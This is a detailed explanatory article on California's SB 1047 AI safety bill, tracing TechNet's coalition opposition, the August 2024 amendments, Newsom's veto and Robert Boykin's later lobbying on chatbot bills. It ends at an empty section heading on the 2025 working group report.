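# TechNet, Robert Boykin and California's SB 1047, from the 2024 amendments to the 2025 working group report

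## SB 1047, TechNet and who spoke for it

California Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. The legislature amended it heavily in August 2024 and passed it at the end of that month, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. TechNet, a trade association of technology executives that lobbies Congress and the states, opposed the bill both before and after the August amendments and joined other business groups in asking Newsom to veto it. Robert Boykin joined TechNet as its executive director for California in March 2025, more than five months after the veto. The spring 2024 letters list his predecessor, Dylan Hoffman, beside TechNet's name.

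Most of TechNet's recorded argument on the bill is in joint letters led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber). These letters present the shared position of the coalition of business groups that signed them. TechNet's signature shows that it agreed with that position, but a statement of its own would be stronger evidence of which objections mattered most to it.

### What the bill required before August 2024

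SB 1047 went through ten amended versions, and its design changed considerably even before August. The fullest official account of the bill as it stood that summer is *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a June 18 hearing.

A newly trained model was a "covered model" if its developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Staff estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of that computation, so in June 2024 the bill covered no model known to exist. From 2027, a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, could change the computation threshold by regulation, but only the legislature could change the $100 million threshold.

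The March version of the bill, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), had no cost test and also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. Wiener announced the addition of the cost test at a town hall, where he said "I want this to be light touch", according to Transformer's news report *Wiener*. He also answered the charge that large technology companies had drafted the bill, citing TechNet's opposition as evidence that they had not.

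The bill's duties were aimed at preventing "critical harms", which it defined to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on that scale from a model acting on its own, if the same conduct by a human would be a serious or violent felony, and other harms of comparable severity.

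Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to specify the tests used to support that assurance and when the developer would order a shutdown. Senior staff were responsible for compliance, and the developer had to give the state a copy of the protocol. The shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled. The committee's staff stressed this limit for the benefit of people who download open-source models.

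Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and to add reasonable safeguards. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2028, the developer would also have needed a certificate from an accredited outside auditor.

Business groups particularly disliked the paperwork the bill required. A developer had to certify compliance to the Frontier Model Division each year for as long as a covered model stayed in use, and report any safety incident to it within 72 hours. The official digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* show that the certification was under penalty of perjury until the August amendments removed both the perjury clause and the Division.

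The Attorney General would enforce the bill and could seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order a model shut down or deleted, but only after harm had occurred or when a threat to public safety was imminent.

The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, keep records for seven years, and be able to cut that customer off. Other provisions protected whistleblowers and set out plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

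The committee's own staff doubted one part of this design. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, often by someone other than its original developer. Under the June text, responsibility passed to the party doing the fine-tuning only once the extra training reached 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the threshold for a new model. Below that level, the original developer remained responsible for the result. "It is not clear that this is possible," staff wrote. Staff cited leaked specifications, which they warned might be unreliable, that put the initial training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. They also cited OpenAI's report that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 samples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. The first figure is 65 million times the second. The coalition complained all year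 about liability for other people's modifications, and the committee conceded part of the technical point here, though it otherwise called the bill's requirements "not onerous."

The spring version required a developer to decide, before training began, whether it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability. If the developer concluded that it could, it had to certify this under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, it took on the bill's main safety duties. An April 30 amendment made this step an optional "limited duty exemption", and the June amendments removed it. The coalition wrote its two spring letters about those earlier texts, so some of its complaints in them do not apply to the bill that reached Newsom.

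### From introduction to veto

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. In California, this means they promoted it from outside the legislature alongside its author. The dates below come from the legislative history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
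| February 7 | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee approves it | 9–0 |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee approves it | 11–0 |
| May 16 | Senate Appropriations Committee approves it | 5–0 |
| May 21 | Senate passes it | 32–1 |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee approves it | 8–0 |
| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee approves it | 9–1 |
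| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations Committee approves it with amendments | 11–3 |
| August 19 and 22 | Assembly amends the text | |
| August 28 | Assembly passes it | 48–16 |
| August 29 | Senate accepts the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |
| September 9 | Legislature sends it to the governor | |
| September 29 | Newsom vetoes it | |

Secondary accounts disagree about the Assembly vote. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), the official record, lists 48 members in favor and 16 against in the August 28 roll call. In the Senate, votes against the bill rose from one in May to nine in August, although the amendments in between had dropped several provisions that business groups disliked.

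### What TechNet is and how it lobbied

TechNet describes itself as a national, bipartisan network of chief executives and senior executives in the "innovation economy". Its members are companies. UTeach's *Vice Chair*, an older profile of a TechNet official on a University of Texas site, describes members ranging from startups to some of the world's best-known companies, in fields including information technology, biotechnology, e-commerce and finance.

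TechNet does much of its work in state capitals. Its 50-state program divides the country into regions, each under an executive director who builds relationships with legislators and lobbies on bills and regulations. The California director works from Sacramento and also covers neighboring states. When TechNet announced Boykin's appointment, its head of state policy said the association was already tracking more than 2,600 bills introduced across the country that year. With that caseload, TechNet has an obvious reason to sign letters that a larger ally has drafted.

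On March 26, 2024, a week before the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing, CalChamber (2024) wrote to the committee's members, with copies to the governor's office, Wiener's office and the committee's staff. The letter's heading gave the position, "oppose", and the version of the bill to which it applied. Ronak Daylami, a CalChamber policy advocate, signed for eight organizations, including her own, and the letter listed each organization with its representative's name.

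Such a letter puts its signers on the official record. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis ended with a list of nine opponents: the eight signers and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that wrote separately. The analysis also quoted several paragraphs of the letter, which it attributed to "the coalition of industry associations". A legislator reading it would have learned that TechNet opposed the bill and what the coalition's reasons were, but not what TechNet alone might have added.

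Hearings leave less room for argument. At the Assembly committee's June 18 session, the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed two witnesses on each side of a bill and two minutes for each witness, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). Everyone else could state only a name, an affiliation and a position. The coalition's May letter had ten organizations on it, so most of them could expect to do no more than that.

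A "floor alert" is a short bulletin that lobbyists send to every member of a chamber shortly before a floor vote, asking for a yes or a no. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) went out on August 23, the day after the last amendments and five days before the Assembly voted. It asked for a "no" and listed the coalition's arguments. Its text names CalChamber but refers to the other groups only as "above organizations", so it is weak evidence of TechNet's position that day.

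Better evidence of TechNet's position after the amendments comes from two weeks later. CalChamber's *Request for Veto* (2024), a letter to Newsom dated September 6, lists TechNet among its signers. The coalition had eight organizations in March, ten in May and fourteen by the time of this letter. The newcomers included local chambers of commerce and the National Venture Capital Association.

### Hoffman in 2024, Boykin from 2025

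Two of these letters, dated March 26 and May 8, list "TechNet, Dylan Hoffman" among the signers. The May 8 letter was addressed to the Senate Appropriations Committee, and the Software and Information Industry Association, which also signed it, keeps a copy on its website (SIIA, 2024). Hoffman was TechNet's executive director for California and the Southwest. TechNet had announced his hiring around the start of 2022.

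TechNet's staff biography, *Dylan Hoffman*, records that Hoffman had been legislative director to Assemblymember Jesse Gabriel and later ran California government affairs for the Internet Association, another industry group. Gabriel voted for SB 1047.

The letters do not show how much of the coalition's argument was Hoffman's own. Daylami signed them, and Hoffman's name appears only in the list. The September veto request no longer lists individual representatives, only organizations. Hoffman may well have approved it for TechNet, but the letter does not show who did.

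Boykin later took the same post. He had spent more than ten years on the staff of the State Assembly. He started in the sergeant-at-arms' office, then became scheduler and executive assistant to Assemblymember Susan Bonilla and later chief of staff to Assemblymember Jose Medina. According to his TechNet staff biography, *Robert Boykin*, his first job outside the Assembly was government relations manager at Argo AI, a developer of self-driving car technology. He came to TechNet from the California Association of Health Plans, where he was a legislative advocate.

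TechNet's announcement gives Boykin's first day as March 17 but omits the year, and TechNet's *New Hires*, a running list of appointments, has no dates. The other evidence all points to 2025. Hoffman was still signing for TechNet on March 26 and May 8, 2024. March 17 was a Sunday in 2024, an unlikely first day at work, and a Monday in 2025. Boykin's dated public statements for TechNet come from 2025, when the legislature was already working on Wiener's next AI bill, SB 53.

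## What the August 2024 amendments changed and why the coalition still objected

TechNet had twice signed a long list of objections to SB 1047 before Wiener amended the bill in August 2024. Most of the objections were in the coalition's letter of March 26, and the coalition repeated many of them word for word on May 8.

### The objections TechNet signed in the spring

In March, the coalition objected most sharply to the safety determination that the bill then required before training. It called this a "catch-22", arguing that a developer has to train a model to test it but could not train it before making the determination. This overstated the rule, since a developer that could not make the determination could still train the model under the bill's main safety duties.

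In May the coalition dismissed the April 30 switch to an optional "limited duty exemption" as "a distinction without a difference", because the new definition mirrored the old one and a developer without the exemption had the same duties as before. That was a fair reading. The coalition also thought some other April changes made the bill worse, particularly the express authorization of punitive damages.

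The coalition's other objections persisted after the spring drafts. It argued that the Frontier Model Division would have a "sweeping" remit and would write safety tests that might conflict with those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. It worried about the security of company secrets in the Division's files and proposed that developers keep the documents themselves. It objected to certification under penalty of perjury, arguing that no developer could be certain enough of a model's safety to swear to it.

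The coalition wanted liability to rest with the user who intended the harm. It thought a size threshold would catch safe large models and miss dangerous small ones. It also objected that cloud companies would have to identify customers, guess their intentions and be able to shut them down. It argued that the federal government was already acting. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers of models that posed serious national risks to notify the government and share safety test results.

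TechNet said little about the bill that spring. At the June 18 hearing, according to the CalMatters transcript, Hoffman said only that he was there "on behalf of Technet, respectfully opposed." BSA, another software trade group, registered as "opposed unless amended", meaning it would drop its opposition in return for named changes. Hoffman made no such offer. CalChamber's Daylami called the June amendments the most substantial so far but said they did "very little" for the coalition's fundamental concerns.

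### What changed in August

Wiener announced the next round of amendments on August 15, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill. Many of the changes came from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which had offered its support if he amended the bill. Crouse (2024), in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, quoted Wiener as saying he had "addressed the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry."

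Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, made the sponsors' case for the amended bill in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He presented the Division's removal as an answer to complaints about overhead. The amendments gave the Division's three most important tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency: updating the computation threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. They kept the Board of Frontier Models to oversee that work and expanded it from five members to nine.

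Developers would send the Attorney General a "statement of compliance" instead of a certification under penalty of perjury. The Attorney General could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. "Reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, replaced "reasonable assurance". Calvin said this last change was made because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. A developer would have to do what a reasonable person would have done in its position.

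Two further changes dealt with fine-tuning. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on computation to fine-tune a covered model would not count as a developer, and no agency could alter that figure. The bill also limited critical harm to harm that the developer's model had "caused or materially enabled". Calvin argued that the developer would not be liable if a malicious user could have built an equally dangerous model from scratch and the developer's model had not helped.

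Some of the amendments added duties. Developers would have to publish redacted copies of their safety protocols and audit reports, and auditors would have to follow binding state rules. The final bill also required annual audits starting in 2026, whereas the June version had required an auditor's certificate starting in 2028.

The table sets the spring objections against the bill as it stood after August and the coalition's position on August 23.

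| Objection in March and May | The bill after the August amendments | The coalition's position on August 23 |
|---|---|---|
| A new regulator with a sweeping remit | Division removed; main tasks moved to the Government Operations Agency | No mention |
| Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance signed by a senior officer | Acknowledged as a concern the amendments had touched |
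| Penalties of 10 to 30 percent of development cost | Same percentages, but of computation cost only, and only for harm or imminent risk | No specific reply; liability risks remain "significant" |
| Liability for other people's uses | Reasonable care; harm "caused or materially enabled"; $10 million fine-tuning threshold | Liability still "untenable" |
| Size thresholds | Computation and cost still define a covered model | Still "overly broad and too narrow" |
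| Shutdown capability | Kept, for models the developer controls | Still an unreasonable "kill switch" |
| Customer identification by cloud companies | Kept | Still intrusive, and likely to drive customers abroad |
| Conflict with federal work | State guidance and auditor rules must be consistent with federal guidance | A national approach is still preferable |

### The coalition's reply

In the August 23 floor alert, CalChamber conceded that Wiener had dealt with some concerns, naming perjury and "the timing of training", but maintained that the amendments "fail to address the vast majority of the bill's core concerns". TechNet signed the September 6 veto request from the California Chamber of Commerce (2024), which repeats most of this argument. There the signatories conceded less, saying that the amendments had touched issues "at the edges of the bill" and giving perjury as the only example.

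The alert did not mention the change to the Division, an omission that is hard to defend because the coalition had given the Division one of the longest paragraphs in its May letter. It also left out that Wiener had nearly granted the coalition's request about company documents. Under the final bill, developers kept the full versions and sent the state redacted copies, although the Attorney General could demand the originals.

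The coalition thought the state should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone. No amendment of this kind could meet that objection, because every version of SB 1047 regulated development. The coalition argued that developers would stop releasing models openly if they might be held responsible for other people's versions. Startups, academics and small businesses would then lose the models they build on, even though the bill placed no duty on them. The coalition also argued that countries with looser rules would catch up.

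The coalition saw the safety commitments that leading AI companies had made to the White House as evidence that a national approach was already taking shape. The Office of Senator Wiener used such commitments to argue for the bill, which it said "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made."

### Who answers for a fine-tuned model

The coalition explained its objection on liability by comparing a model to an engine. It asked lawmakers to imagine requiring the designer of a powerful engine to guarantee that nobody could ever use it to build an unreasonably dangerous car. The designer would also be "automatically liable" for any harm the car did, even if the engine had no defect and the designer had no part in building the car. The coalition's real-world example was a third party fine-tuning a model on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons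 data that the original developer had never used.

We can test that case against the final text the California Legislature sent to Newsom, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Suppose company A trains and releases a covered model, and company B fine-tunes a copy on weapons data.

If B spends $2 million, it is not a developer and has none of a developer's duties under the bill, although other laws still apply to it. B would become a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them.

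A's responsibility for B's version is less clear than either side suggested. A's duties extend to "covered model derivatives", which include copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. But the final text adds the condition that the cost of this computation "exceeds ten million dollars". Read literally, that condition excludes a $2 million fine-tune. The June definition, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized it, had no cost condition, so the phrase looks like a drafting mistake. A court might have read the two figures together as a single ceiling, which would have made B's version a derivative.

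A could not have used the mistake to escape its duties. Before training, it would have had to describe how its tests assessed the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning. A's original model, which would certainly have been covered, might itself have "materially enabled" the harm.

To obtain a civil penalty, the Attorney General would have had to show that a developer broke one of its duties, for example by failing to take reasonable care over safeguards or by releasing a model despite an unreasonable risk. The violation would also have to have caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. In judging the developer's care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

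A would have had defenses too. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that A's creation or release of the model had not materially enabled. The main dispute would probably have been over the second exclusion. A could have argued that the dangerous knowledge came from B's data, and the Attorney General could have argued that the data was useless without A's model. The bill did not define "materially enable", so a court would have had to decide.

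If B spends $12 million fine-tuning A's model, it passes the cost test, but it becomes a developer only if the money also buys 3 × 10^25 operations. At that price, 10^26 operations, the minimum for a new covered model, would cost $40 million, yet such a model must also cost more than $100 million. So B would reach the threshold only if A had used far more than the minimum computation or if computation had become much cheaper since A trained its model. If B does reach it, B's version is a new covered model, and B must write its own safety protocol, arrange audits and refrain from releasing the model if the risk is unreasonable. Otherwise, B's version is clearly a derivative and A's duties extend to it. Calvin's summary mentioned only the $10 million figure, which made it sound easier for responsibility to pass to B than it was.

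Even when a company that built on another developer's model counted as a developer itself, the original developer still had a duty. Its testing procedure had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model capable of critical harm.

Under this text, the words "guarantee" and "automatically liable" in the engine comparison are wrong. A would have owed reasonable care, and a harm alone would not have proved that A had breached that duty. But the coalition was right that A could be liable for a weapon made with a version it had no part in building, which was a serious objection for a company deciding whether to release a model openly. The $10 million threshold did not reduce that exposure, because it protected the person doing the fine-tuning. A also could not have passed the liability on through its license terms, because the bill voided any contract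 that shifted liability to someone in exchange for using the developer's product.

The coalition also asked whether it could ever be "reasonable" to release a model if the developer could not rule out later misuse. The bill prohibited only "unreasonable" risk, so some such releases must have been allowed. But it gave no figure for how much risk was too much, and developers would have had to wait for guidance or a court case to clarify the limit.

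### Phishing, shutdown and customer checks

The coalition claimed that "critical harms" included "automated phishing campaigns", but this was true only of very large campaigns, and the coalition did not mention the bill's $500 million damage threshold. A cyberattack still had to hit critical infrastructure and cause either mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The same threshold applied to a model acting with limited human oversight, although the final text had widened the range of crimes that counted, from serious or violent felonies to any listed crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. A largely autonomous phishing operation that stole $500 million could therefore have qualified.

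Its description of the shutdown duty was also incomplete. Like the June version, the final text did not extend the duty to copies outside the developer's control. It also required the developer to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Daylami had made a better argument in June, that a shutdown might cut off harmless products built on the same model, and the final text did not rule that out.

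Cloud companies had more to object to. The bill required them to identify large customers, be able to cut them off, collect their payment and contact details, and log the IP addresses used for access, though they could accept corporate contact details in place of an individual's. The coalition also told legislators that cloud companies would have to predict whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model, but the final text said "train". The coalition had used the same quotation in March and seems not to have checked it against the new version.

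### How others judged the amended bill

Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Anthropic would have had to comply with the bill, so its view of the costs deserves some weight. It shared the coalition's dislike of the customer checks and worried about ambiguous audit rules. But it listed liability for downstream misuse among the bill's benefits. It argued that developers can do a great deal to prevent foreseeable misuse, and that linking their liability to the quality of their safety protocols would give them a reason to do so. The coalition expected developers to respond to the same provision by withholding their models.

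Two members of Congress from California, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, came closer to the coalition's view. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) credited Wiener with "great improvements", especially public reporting, but still opposed the bill. They argued that the science of testing models was too immature to support such a law, and that a developer in another state could release a dangerous model that Californians would then download. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI was harsher, calling the amendments "more about optics than substance" and saying they did little for universities and open-source developers.

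The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, thought Wiener had conceded too much. In *California SB 1047*, its founders, Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), wrote that the technology lobby had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". They mainly complained that the Attorney General could now sue only after a model had caused harm. The final text does not support this, because it allowed penalties for an imminent threat to public safety and let the Attorney General seek an injunction without first showing that harm had occurred. Anthropic had read the injunction clause the same way two days earlier, and counted it among the bill's remaining faults. Calvin answered that California courts already grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the Attorney General would still have had to meet a demanding standard.

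## The request for a veto and the response when it came

Industry groups were asking Newsom for a veto within a day of the Senate's final vote on SB 1047. On August 30, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) and SIIA, the software trade group that had joined the coalition's May letter, sent him their *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), which warned of damage to innovation, the state's economy and national security. TechNet asked for a veto a week later, in a September 6 letter that Daylami signed for CalChamber, TechNet and twelve other organizations.

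### What was new in the September letter

In August, the coalition had complained that the amendments did too little. Now CalChamber and the other signatories told Newsom that no amendment could have helped, because nobody can "fine-tune or clarify" a bill that is broken "at its core". A California governor can sign a flawed bill and ask the legislature to correct it the following year, and this argument gave Newsom a reason not to do that with SB 1047.

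The coalition also told Newsom that there was no hurry. It said SB 1047 would regulate a technology that did not yet exist, to guard against threats that "in no way appear to be imminent". The claim about the technology was roughly true, since as of June no known model had been large enough for the bill to cover. The coalition gave no evidence for its claim about the threats. It urged Newsom not to let "hyperbolic statements" or the November election rush him, since California could still act the next year whoever won.

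The coalition made another new argument about the state budget, which was in poor shape that year. It warned that investors would see California as hostile and take their money to other technology hubs, costing the state "tens of millions of dollars" in future tax revenue. It did not explain how it reached that figure.

Wiener had often justified the bill by pointing to Congress's failure to act on social media and data privacy. The coalition replied that AI was different because the federal government was already working on it. The signatories said they would "even support" a California executive order or a bill the next year, perhaps built on safety standards just released by the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST. This committed them to very little, since they named no duty they would accept, and one of the precedents they praised was the White House's voluntary commitments.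 Some of the federal work was also unfinished. NIST's guidance on the misuse of powerful models was still a draft when TechNet (2024) submitted comments on it on September 10.

### Newsom's veto message

Newsom returned the bill unsigned on September 29. The table compares the reasons that Newsom (2024) gave the Senate with the coalition's.

| Question | The coalition, September 6 | Newsom, September 29 |
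|---|---|---|
| Do size and cost measure risk well? | No; cheaper, more efficient models could cause critical harm unchecked | No; smaller, specialized models may prove as dangerous or more so |
| What should the law look at? | Uses of AI, not its development | Whether a system works in high-risk settings, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data |
| How urgent is the problem? | The threats do not appear imminent | The state cannot wait for a catastrophe |
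| Who should act? | The federal government, with California following its standards | California alone, if the evidence supports it |
| Should original developers answer for other people's versions? | No; this was its most detailed objection | No comment |
| What about customer checks and shutdown? | "Intrusive and unreasonable" | No criticism |
| What is at stake for the economy? | 35 of the 50 leading AI companies; tax revenue | 32 of the 50 leading AI companies; innovation |

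The veto request and Newsom's response were closest on the size threshold. He thought that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. His description of the bill was loose, because its duties applied to the model as a whole and concerned critical harm. A developer would not have needed a new safety protocol for each everyday use. The alternative he suggested also has a weakness, because someone trying to build a weapon could get help from an ordinary chatbot that was not deployed in a high-risk setting.

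In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He said that developers must adopt safety protocols, which was the bill's central requirement, and that bad actors should face clear and enforceable consequences.

Newsom also rejected the view that California had no role in national security. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, provided it rested on "empirical evidence and science". The coalition wanted California to follow federal guidance, though it had not ruled out state action. Newsom mentioned the same AI Safety Institute only as one of several expert efforts that could inform policymakers, alongside his own agencies' studies of AI threats to critical infrastructure.

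### Why the overlap proves little

These similarities do not show that the letter caused the veto. Newsom could have found the same points in many other places, including his own speeches. The coalition quoted one he gave at a symposium at UC Berkeley earlier that year, in which he warned against over-regulating and said that if "we chase a shiny object, we could put ourselves in a perilous position." Lobbyists have good reason to pick arguments a governor already believes, so some of the resemblance may have started with Newsom.

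Newsom called for empirical evidence throughout his veto message, a demand the coalition did not make in its letter. Lofgren had made the same demand in her letters about the bill. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI* (2024), she repeated that any framework for AI risk "should be based on empirical data". Newsom also did not address the coalition's most detailed complaint, which was about liability.

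Newsom seems to have been undecided well after the letter arrived. In mid-September, he stood backstage at a Salesforce conference in San Francisco while two leaders in the field argued over the bill. "Should I sign it, or should I not?" he recalled thinking, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). He told the newspaper that the outcome of a bill like this "depends on who the last person on the call was". If he meant that, the letter was sent too early, three weeks before his decision.

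Many others were also pressing Newsom. Meta opposed the bill, while OpenAI and Representative Nancy Pelosi worried that it would stifle innovation. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2024, though this covered dozens of other measures too. The Los Angeles Times also described Newsom's long friendship with the industry, which began during his years in San Francisco city government, and the technology executives who each gave more than $100,000 to his campaign against a recall. Its account does not mention TechNet. TechNet's letter may have helped persuade him, but its effect can't be separated from everyone else's using the public record.

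### Who praised the veto

At least four of the letter's fourteen signatories praised the veto in public. Jennifer Barrera, the president of CalChamber, said the group was "grateful" to Newsom and asked that any new policies in 2025 "conform to national standards". The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) called the bill "heavy-handed and misguided" and again raised the liability argument that Newsom had left out. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group said it shared the bill's aims but had feared a "chilling effect" on AI development. The L.A. Area Chamber (2024) objected to regulating the technology "rather than its high-risk applications", which was close to Newsom's reasoning.

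No statement on the veto has turned up from TechNet, its president Linda Moore, its head of state policy David Edmonson, or Hoffman. TechNet listed twelve press releases between July 1 and October 1, 2024, none of them about SB 1047. A later list from TechNet (2024), covering late October and November, has nothing on the veto either. TechNet probably made no statement, but the two lists leave out most of October, and it could have sent a comment directly to a reporter.

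TechNet's own announcements that autumn were mostly about federal legislation. On September 19, TechNet endorsed seven federal AI bills. Six days later, it backed two bills to make the AI Safety Institute permanent, and Moore praised the institute's "robust, scientific approach" to risk.

On October 31, a month after the veto, TechNet (2024) asked the leaders of Congress for "full federal preemption", a federal law overriding state AI laws. Carl Holshouser, its executive vice president, wrote that TechNet was tracking 473 AI bills in the states, up from 69 in 2023, and that differing state rules would be hardest on small businesses. He also asked Congress to fit each party's responsibilities to its "technical limitations", a general version of the coalition's complaint about liability.

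Holshouser did not mention SB 1047, but his letter is better evidence of TechNet's priorities than anything TechNet signed with the coalition. The letter also fits poorly with the September offer to support a California bill the next year, because full preemption could have overridden that bill too.

### What the critics said

In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Scott Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". He mocked Newsom for complaining both that the bill did not go far enough and that it went too far. This was not quite fair, since a poorly chosen threshold can cover safe models and miss dangerous ones. Wiener had a stronger complaint about timing. He said he would have welcomed these criticisms from the governor's office while the legislature could still change the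 bill. He also dismissed voluntary commitments, which the coalition had held up as a model, as unenforceable and rarely good for the public.

The bill's sponsors disputed the coalition's claim that there was time to wait. Calvin said that catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly" and called the veto a "dangerous gamble". Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice warned that AI systems might soon help shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry" for the bill's failure. In the group's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), she said that 80 percent of voters nationally supported the bill.

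Only one of these critics singled out TechNet. In Consumer Watchdog's *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It*, Justin Kloczko listed five bills that TechNet had opposed and Newsom had just vetoed. Besides SB 1047, they were:

- AB 1949, on companies' use of children's data;
- AB 2286, which would have required human safety drivers in heavy self-driving trucks;
- AB 3061, on reporting collisions involving autonomous vehicles;
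- AB 3048, which would have made web browsers offer a single privacy opt-out.

Kloczko noted that TechNet's members include Meta, Apple, Google and Amazon, and concluded that Newsom had "joined their team".

The list shows that TechNet often got the result it wanted that month. But Kloczko chose the bills from Newsom's vetoes, so the list cannot show how often TechNet lost. Newsom also signed 17 AI bills that season, along with SB 976, a limit on addictive social media feeds for minors that other technology trade groups had opposed. He had vetoed a similar self-driving truck bill the year before.

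### Boykin and the veto of AB 1064

A year later, Newsom vetoed a different bill, AB 1064 by Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, and Boykin praised that veto. The bill covered companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing human relationship with the user. It would have barred companies from offering one to anyone under 18 if the chatbot could foreseeably encourage self-harm, engage in sexually explicit exchanges or cause certain other harms.

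TechNet campaigned openly against AB 1064. In September 2025, Lima-Strong reported in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* that TechNet had spent about $10,000 on more than a dozen digital ads against the bill. One warned that it would "slam the brakes" on innovation, another that teachers "won't be equipped to prepare students for the future". TechNet had also reported nearly $200,000 of lobbying in California in the first half of the year, across all the bills it worked on. Boykin told Lima-Strong that AB 1064 "imposes vague and unworkable restrictions".

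Boykin was only slightly less critical of SB 243, a milder bill that required companies to warn users that they were talking to a machine and to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. He said it set "clearer rules" but that TechNet still had concerns. By then, CCIA and Chamber of Progress had come to favor SB 243 as the alternative.

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 and signed SB 243. In his veto message, reprinted in the California State Assembly's *Governor's Veto* (2025), he wrote that AB 1064's restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using the products it covered. An industry coalition led by CCIA had made almost the same argument. The similarity is closer than any between the SB 1047 letter and the veto of SB 1047.

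Boykin responded on October 13, according to *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025). In TechNet's release, which is undated, he thanked Newsom for his "thoughtful consideration and ultimate veto" and said the bill threatened students' access to learning tools, "potentially life-saving medical treatments" and crisis services. The point about learning tools had some basis, since the bill's definition could cover general-purpose chatbots that students also use for schoolwork. Boykin did not say which medical treatments he meant.

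Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor, instead blamed the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025). The spending Lima-Strong found for TechNet and three other industry groups totals well under $1 million, but that excludes spending by individual companies and all lobbying after June.

Newsom promised to work on another children's bill in 2026, and Boykin said TechNet looked forward to helping with "a more balanced approach". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)*, TechNet has since opposed SB 300, which would tighten SB 243's protections for minors. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1119* records that CalChamber again led a coalition against another chatbot bill, while TechNet wrote separately about the bill's overlap with SB 243.

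## The working group's 2025 report and TechNet's position on SB 53

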